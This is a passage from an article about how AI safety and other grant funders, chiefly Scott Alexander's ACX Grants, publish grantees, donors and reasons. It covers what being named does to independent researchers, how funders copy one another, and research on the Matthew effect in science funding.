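| Lightcone Commons | If a funder or evaluator publishes it | Same | Same | Same | No opt-out mentioned |

Three of these funders have supported Apart Research, and each reported its grant differently. Alexander listed $59,000 in 2024 with a joke in place of a reason. A few weeks later, the LTFF awarded $272,800 for research sprints and fellowships. It listed the grant under Ashgro, the organisation that handled the money, and named Apart in the description. In 2025, Richard Ngo gave $100,000 through Manifund. His entry is the only one of the three that gives a reason. He wrote, in one sentence, that hands-on experiments are probably the best form of AI safety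 outreach and that Apart runs them well.

### Larger funders

Large funders are not consistently more secretive than small ones. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $19.86 million in its 2024 round. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists the total for each organisation and how much came from each of three groups of recommenders. Readers can therefore see whether support for an organisation was broad or came from one group, but not why. Habryka notes that the fund has published all its recommendations for more than six years.

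Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has arranged more than a billion dollars of grants for the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz alone. Habryka says that many of these grants, but not all, are public. Journalists can use this information. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a non-profit that had investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, so readers can take that funding into account when they assess Redwood's findings.

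Longview Philanthropy discloses less to the public. Its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, but Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* offers the report on those grants to potential donors of more than $100,000. This makes the fund accountable to the donors who can give the most, but doesn't help smaller donors or researchers trying to work out which projects already have money.

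Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, publishes the reasons for its grants as well as the amounts. For example, it explains that its $63,000 grant to the EvalEval Coalition will pay for a public dashboard of AI test results, because different testing conditions make existing scores hard to compare.

How openly a funder reports its grants may depend more on the kind of recipient than on the funder's size. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly supports organisations, which usually want donors to know about them, while the LTFF paid many individuals' living costs. But Manifund's regrantors also support individuals, and Manifund lists grants as small as $50. A funder that pays individuals can still publish everything, although it may lose some applicants.

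### Anonymous donors

A funder can name all its grantees without naming its donors. Alexander names most of his grantees, but many of his donors have stayed anonymous. Lightcone Commons also accepts anonymous donors, and Habryka lets evaluators use pseudonyms, though he expects funders to trust pseudonymous evaluators less.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is more open about its backers. Its Alignment Project funds research on keeping AI systems under control, and the institute lists the companies, charities and public bodies whose contributions brought the project's funding to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this. The institute announced its first 60 grantees after shortlisting 101 proposals from more than 800 applications.

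Secrecy about grantees mainly affects donors, who can't check what their money paid for, while secrecy about donors affects everyone else. Because the institute names OpenAI as a donor, outsiders can ask whether an AI company's money influences which safety research goes ahead, but they can't ask the same about an anonymous donor to ACX Grants or Lightcone Commons, even if every grantee is named.

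## What being listed does for and to independent researchers

Whether a funder publishes grantees' names matters more to the grantees than to donors. An independent researcher has no salary from a university, company or institute, and a published grant may be the only outside sign that their work is good.

In his 2022 retrospective, Alexander explained why funders look for credentials. He imagined a manager choosing between two programmers whose specialties he has never heard of. The manager hires the one with the Harvard degree, who probably isn't lying about knowing the basics of computing. A researcher without such a degree can point to a grant instead. The next funder then knows that somebody read the proposal and paid for it, and can read a few sentences on why.

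### Help beyond the money

Several grantees told Alexander in 2022 that exposure on his blog had mattered as much as the money. Some had found employees or expert consultants through it. This surprised Alexander, because he hadn't been trying to provide exposure. Trevor Klee, who received $20,000 in 2021 for his drug company, later wrote in an Astral Codex Ten comment that the money helped but "the credibility also helped a lot".

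The smallest grants come closest to showing what exposure does on its own. In 2021 Alexander gave Nell Watson $1,000 toward a hazard symbol for endocrine disruptors, chemicals that mimic hormones, and linked to her website. She had said she cared more about spreading the word than about money. Within a year the IEEE, an engineering body that sets technical standards, had agreed to host the work, and by 2025 her draft standard was in peer review. Nobody knows whether the grant helped her persuade the IEEE.

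Grantees can also use the posts to ask for help. The 2022 follow-up ends with 14 requests for money, staff, legislators and advice on a US visa. In 2025 the team breeding plastic-eating beetles wanted a microbiologist. An Astral Codex Ten reader with a biotechnology degree volunteered, and another suggested a researcher who breeds bacteria that make plastic.

Would-be applicants use the lists to see what gets funded. In the 2025 call, Alexander linked to both earlier lists and highlighted eight example projects. None were in AI safety, so an AI safety researcher had to search the full lists for relevant examples.

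Some grantees did well without being listed. Luca De Leo, whose grant was missing from the 2021 results post, told Alexander that applying was probably "the most pivotal thing I'll ever do", and by 2025 he was running the AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires.

### What happened to the grantees

Alexander asked the 2021 grantees for news in 2022, and asked both the 2021 and 2024 grantees in 2025.

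| | 2021 round, after one year | 2021 round, in 2025 | 2024 round, in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 40 | 40 | 33 |
| No update received | 0 | 13, plus one mix-up over the request | 4 |
| Progress kept private | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Money returned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Later outside funding mentioned | 8 | At least 4 | At least 1 |

A grantee's silence doesn't necessarily mean the project failed. Many grantees told Alexander in 2025 that his request for an update had gone to their spam folders. For eight of the 13 silent projects from 2021, he could direct readers to a website, a publication or a new job because he had named the grantees. He had nothing to add about SD, an undergraduate who had received $5,000 for neutrino research, and readers couldn't search for SD because he had listed only initials. A reader of Astral Codex Ten supplied the missing update on Morgan Rivers, who had received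 a grant to model food supplies in disasters. Rivers was no longer active at the organisation, but the project had led to a peer-reviewed paper.

The grantees who did reply judged their own work. In 2022 they rated their progress from 1 to 10, with 5 meaning about as well as expected. The average was 6.5, and only five of the 33 published ratings were below 5. Alexander suggested that grantees had been too pessimistic when they applied, were exaggerating now, or really had done better than expected. Anyone hoping for more money had a reason to exaggerate, since he published most of the ratings beside the grantees' names. In 2025 the lobbying groups among his grantees looked the most successful, and he wondered whether lobbyists are better than scientists at sounding successful.

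The updates also have no comparison group. One reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested asking rejected applicants how far they had got without a grant. Another objected to Alexander's finding that people with strong credentials usually did better than small, scrappy start-ups. This reader argued that Alexander had partly chosen grantees by their credentials and was probably worse at spotting good applicants who lacked them. If so, a funder who acted on the finding would turn away independent researchers because Alexander was worse at judging them.

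The best evidence that a listing attracts money comes from the first year. Eight of the 40 projects reported new outside funding, and the five that gave amounts had raised about $5.2 million, compared with $337,000 from ACX Grants. Legal Impact for Chickens, which sues factory farms, had raised $800,000, and the prediction-market company Manifold $2.4 million.

A public endorsement seems to help most when other funders already have money to spend. Alexander noted that the FTX Future Fund started giving away very large sums just after his round, and several of his grantees received some of them. The 2024 grantees had no similar windfall, and only one clearly reported later outside funding. Apart Research had money from both Alexander and the Long-Term Future Fund, yet in 2025 Alexander thought it was still "in urgent need of more funding".

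Alexander also tried to value the whole programme, which had cost about $3 million over two rounds. He valued the start-ups among his grantees at roughly $50 million, of which an early investor might own 5 per cent, or $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants had gone to would-be start-ups, so if the charitable projects did equally well, they would be worth about $10 million. He treated this only as a sanity check, since much of the start-up value came from one company.

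Some careers are hard to classify as successes or failures. In 2021 Alexander gave Michael Sklar, a statistics postdoc at Stanford, $100,000 to write software that would help the FDA check new clinical trial designs. Sklar's team won more funding from the FTX Future Fund and made its method about ten million times more efficient. The team showed the method to US and European regulators, who encouraged it to start using the method as a supplementary analysis.

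After OpenAI released GPT-4, the team decided that advanced AI might arrive sooner than expected, switched to AI safety and renamed itself Confirm Labs. It worked on interpretability and on adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. Sklar and a colleague later did interpretability research at Anthropic, and Sklar had returned to open research by mid-2025. Alexander almost always approves of people moving into AI safety, but he wondered what the original project might have become.

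### When funders copy one another

In the retrospective, Alexander hoped his grants would attract bigger funders, and that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, might one day give $10 million to a charity it had learned about through him. He was also alarmed at having that kind of influence. Some applicants told him that Patrick Collison had already paid for part of their project. He tried to judge them independently, but knowing this still "did get them to the top of the pile". Others asked for any amount, so that they could tell someone much richer that Alexander was on board. If every funder secretly relied on the others, his guesses might move far more money than he had given.

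Economists call it an information cascade when funders rely on earlier approvals instead of judging a project afresh. Suppose half of all projects are good and each funder's own judgment is right 70 per cent of the time. If two funders approve a project independently, the chance that it is good is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 84 per cent. A third funder who judges the project unfavourably should lower this estimate to 70 per cent, and might still pay. But if the second funder copied the first, the third funder's doubts cancel out the only independent approval, and the chance is 50 per cent. A list of names and amounts doesn't show whether the approvals were independent.

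Published reasons can help show whether funders judged an applicant independently. The Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* (2021) report describes a $44,552 grant to people working on AI safety infrastructure, one of whom already had money from Open Philanthropy. Another of the EA Funds had referred the application, and the LTFF made the grant largely on its recommendation. A later funder reading this would know not to count the two funds' views as separate judgments. The grant was anonymous, though, so the funder would first have to learn from the applicants that it was theirs.

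Copying is harder to detect among Alexander's own grantees. Emergent Ventures, a grants programme associated with Tyler Cowen, funded the virus researcher EN before Alexander did, and Kurtis Lockhart's urban research centre in Zanzibar after he did. The two programmes may have influenced each other, or the people choosing the grants may just like the same kind of project.

An independent researcher can also lose a grant because another funder has rejected them or might reject them. Some of the 2021 reviewers told Alexander to turn down applicants who looked excellent but were better suited to another funder. They reasoned that such people must have applied there, and that a refusal from the better-suited funder would be strong evidence against them. Alexander had no idea whether this was right, but he followed the advice in some marginal cases.

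An endorsement is also worth less if it is easy to get. Alexander was astonished when an applicant said that George Church, a famous Harvard geneticist, was advising his project. Then more applicants said the same, and an evaluator who worked for Church explained that Church is very nice and bad at saying no. Alexander was cautious about $1 grants for the same reason, and expected them to make up at most a tenth of the 2025 round.

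Alexander's only remedy for copying was to write at length that he didn't know what he was doing and nobody should trust him. By the end of 2022, he hoped his endorsement had helped grantees win FTX money, and thought this might be the programme's most important result.

### What early grants do in academia

We can't separate the effect of a grant from the talent of its recipient using the updates alone. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) came much closer by studying a Dutch programme for researchers who had recently finished their PhDs. Reviewers scored the applicants, and the funder gave €250,000 to everyone above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below it had almost the same scores, so who won was nearly a matter of chance. Any large difference in their later careers was therefore probably due to the grant.

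Among the narrow winners, 26 per cent later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10 per cent of the narrow losers. Not counting the original grant, the winners had collected over twice as much funding as the losers after eight years, a difference of about €180,000. They were also more likely to become full professors (28 per cent, compared with 19 per cent of the losers).

The winners hadn't pulled ahead in publications or citations, so better research doesn't seem to explain the gap. Bol and colleagues thought reviewers might be impressed by the earlier grant, or that it had given winners the time to write better proposals. Losers were also less likely to apply for a mid-career grant (40 per cent did, against 59 per cent of winners).

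As a rough estimate from these figures, giving up explains about 5 of the 16 percentage points between the groups. The losers who applied succeeded 25 per cent of the time (10 / 40), and the winners who applied succeeded 44 per cent of the time (26 / 59). If the losers had applied as often as the winners and succeeded at the same 25 per cent rate, about 15 per cent of them would have won. The estimate assumes that those who gave up were as strong as those who carried on.

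Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis across 14 programmes run by six funders and found a much smaller effect. Near the cut-off, 20 per cent of winners and 18 per cent of losers later won another grant. Winners applied more often, but reviewers didn't give them higher scores, which weakens the case that a grant works by impressing the next funder. But the study only tracked people who reapplied to the same funder, while an ACX grantee mostly hopes to impress a different one.

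None of this research isolates the effect of being named, because the winners received money, encouragement and a line on their CVs together. The average ACX grant is also far smaller than the Dutch one, and many recipients work outside universities, where a rejected applicant may have no job to fall back on. A better test would compare named grantees with anonymous ones, although anonymous grantees can still tell other funders about their grants privately.

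The Dutch results suggest an easy way to help rejected applicants. Bol and colleagues proposed telling them how close they had come, so that the strongest would try again. In his results posts, Alexander assures rejected applicants as a group that many of their ideas were great, which doesn't help any one of them decide whether to reapply.

### The anonymous professor

The doctoral student listed as "D" received $5,000 in 2021 to help him interview for professorships, and he had an offer from a top school within a year. By 2025 he was leading AI safety research at what Alexander called "a good university".

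D had good reason to stay anonymous. In explaining the grant, Alexander wrote that people experienced in building movements think "getting your members into top positions at top colleges is important". If the entry had named D, a hiring committee could have read this while interviewing him and wondered whether it was appointing a scholar or a movement's candidate. Using only an initial let Alexander give his real reason without exposing D to that suspicion.

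Because D is unnamed, readers also have to take one of the round's best results on trust. They can't check where he works or what he has published, or ask whether he would have got the job without the $5,000. Students who want to work on AI safety can't find him through the list. If he now reviews grant applications or advises a government, people who deal with him won't know that a funder paid towards his job search partly to place someone with his views in a university. This may not matter, since the sum is small and the grant is old, but only people who know his name can judge.

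D's anonymity has also weakened. The original entry gave his subject, his career stage and his interest in existential risk, and the later updates added his field of research and that he leads it. Each detail reduces the number of people he could be. Alexander could protect D better by never mentioning him again, but then readers would not know how the grant turned out.

The politician listed as "S" is now a similar case. He lost his election and works on AI policy at a think tank that Alexander describes as well regarded. The anonymity that protected him as a candidate now keeps the think tank's readers from learning about an old financial tie.

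### The costs of being named

A listing can affect a current job as well as a future one. In 2024 Alexander announced $100,000 for Joseph Caissie, then the State Assessor of Alaska, so that he could quit and campaign for land taxes. An entry like this is harmless if the employer already knows the grantee plans to leave. If not, withholding the name for a few months would solve the problem. D's case is harder, because an academic may be looking for jobs for years.

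Some grants reveal personal circumstances, such as illness or a period without work, which grantees sometimes choose to share. Tugrul Irmak, who is developing an artificial kidney, has severe kidney failure himself and planned to climb 41 mountains to raise money for the project. Other grantees need a say in what the funder publishes. *Long Term Future Fund May 2021 Grant Recommendations* (2021) explains that the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) showed grantees the reports before publication. Seeing a draft helps grantees remove a sensitive detail but not hide the grant itself, so the LTFF later let them opt out of reports altogether.

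Researchers may also worry that a rival will take an unfinished idea. Alexander has limited sympathy because he is suspicious of applicants who ask for secrecy. He still funded M's secret gene-editing project, and in 2025 he was waiting for permission to say anything about it. Outsiders can't see the project's results, so they can't use it to judge whether his suspicion is justified.

Keeping an idea off the blog doesn't hide it from the evaluators either. In 2025 Alexander couldn't judge the progress of a company trying to make egg cells from other cells, because the only evaluator he trusted to understand it had recently started a competing company. He doesn't suggest that the evaluator took anything from the application, but initials and delayed naming wouldn't have prevented that. The company would have needed a confidentiality agreement or a different evaluator.

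Named grantees are also graded in public. In 2022 one researcher's project appeared under his name with a score of 1 out of 10, because his PhD had overrun and he hadn't started. He later found the work harder than expected and returned the money, and Alexander praised his honesty. Alexander thought a vaccine group that had received $100,000 had "mostly fizzled out" and that he should have seen this coming. He wrote that he had received no update on two small grants from 2024 and couldn't find anything about either project. Those grantees may have failed, or they may never have seen his email.

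Grantees can reply in the comments, as Klee did when he corrected Alexander's figures for start-up values. But an independent researcher with no press office may not notice the post in time, and a later funder may read the assessment without the reply. Outsiders can also evaluate named grantees, as Nuño Sempere did with LTFF grantees in 2021. A grantee can ask a funder to soften an entry, but has no such arrangement with an outside reviewer.

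Hostile readers may also use a funder's words against a grantee. An opponent of Good Ancestors, for example, could quote what Alexander wrote about reaching small Pacific states as evidence of the group's own motives. Leaving out the name would do little to protect an organisation whose work is public advocacy. Letting the group see the entry before publication would protect it more, but might also remove the frankness that makes the entry useful.

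For an individual, a lasting pseudonym can work better than an initial because readers can follow it from one project to the next. Its owner can build a reputation and show later funders the grant. In 2024 Alexander gave $20,000 to "Gene Smith" to build an open-source tool that predicts intelligence from DNA, and said he expected a big public fight over the technology. A pseudonym protects its owner only until someone connects it to a legal name, and then everything published under it becomes part of that person's record.

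Neither of Alexander's follow-ups describes a grantee who lost a job or faced harassment because of a listing. The follow-ups are a poor guide to how often this happens, though, since a grantee harmed in this way would have little reason to say so on the blog that had named them.
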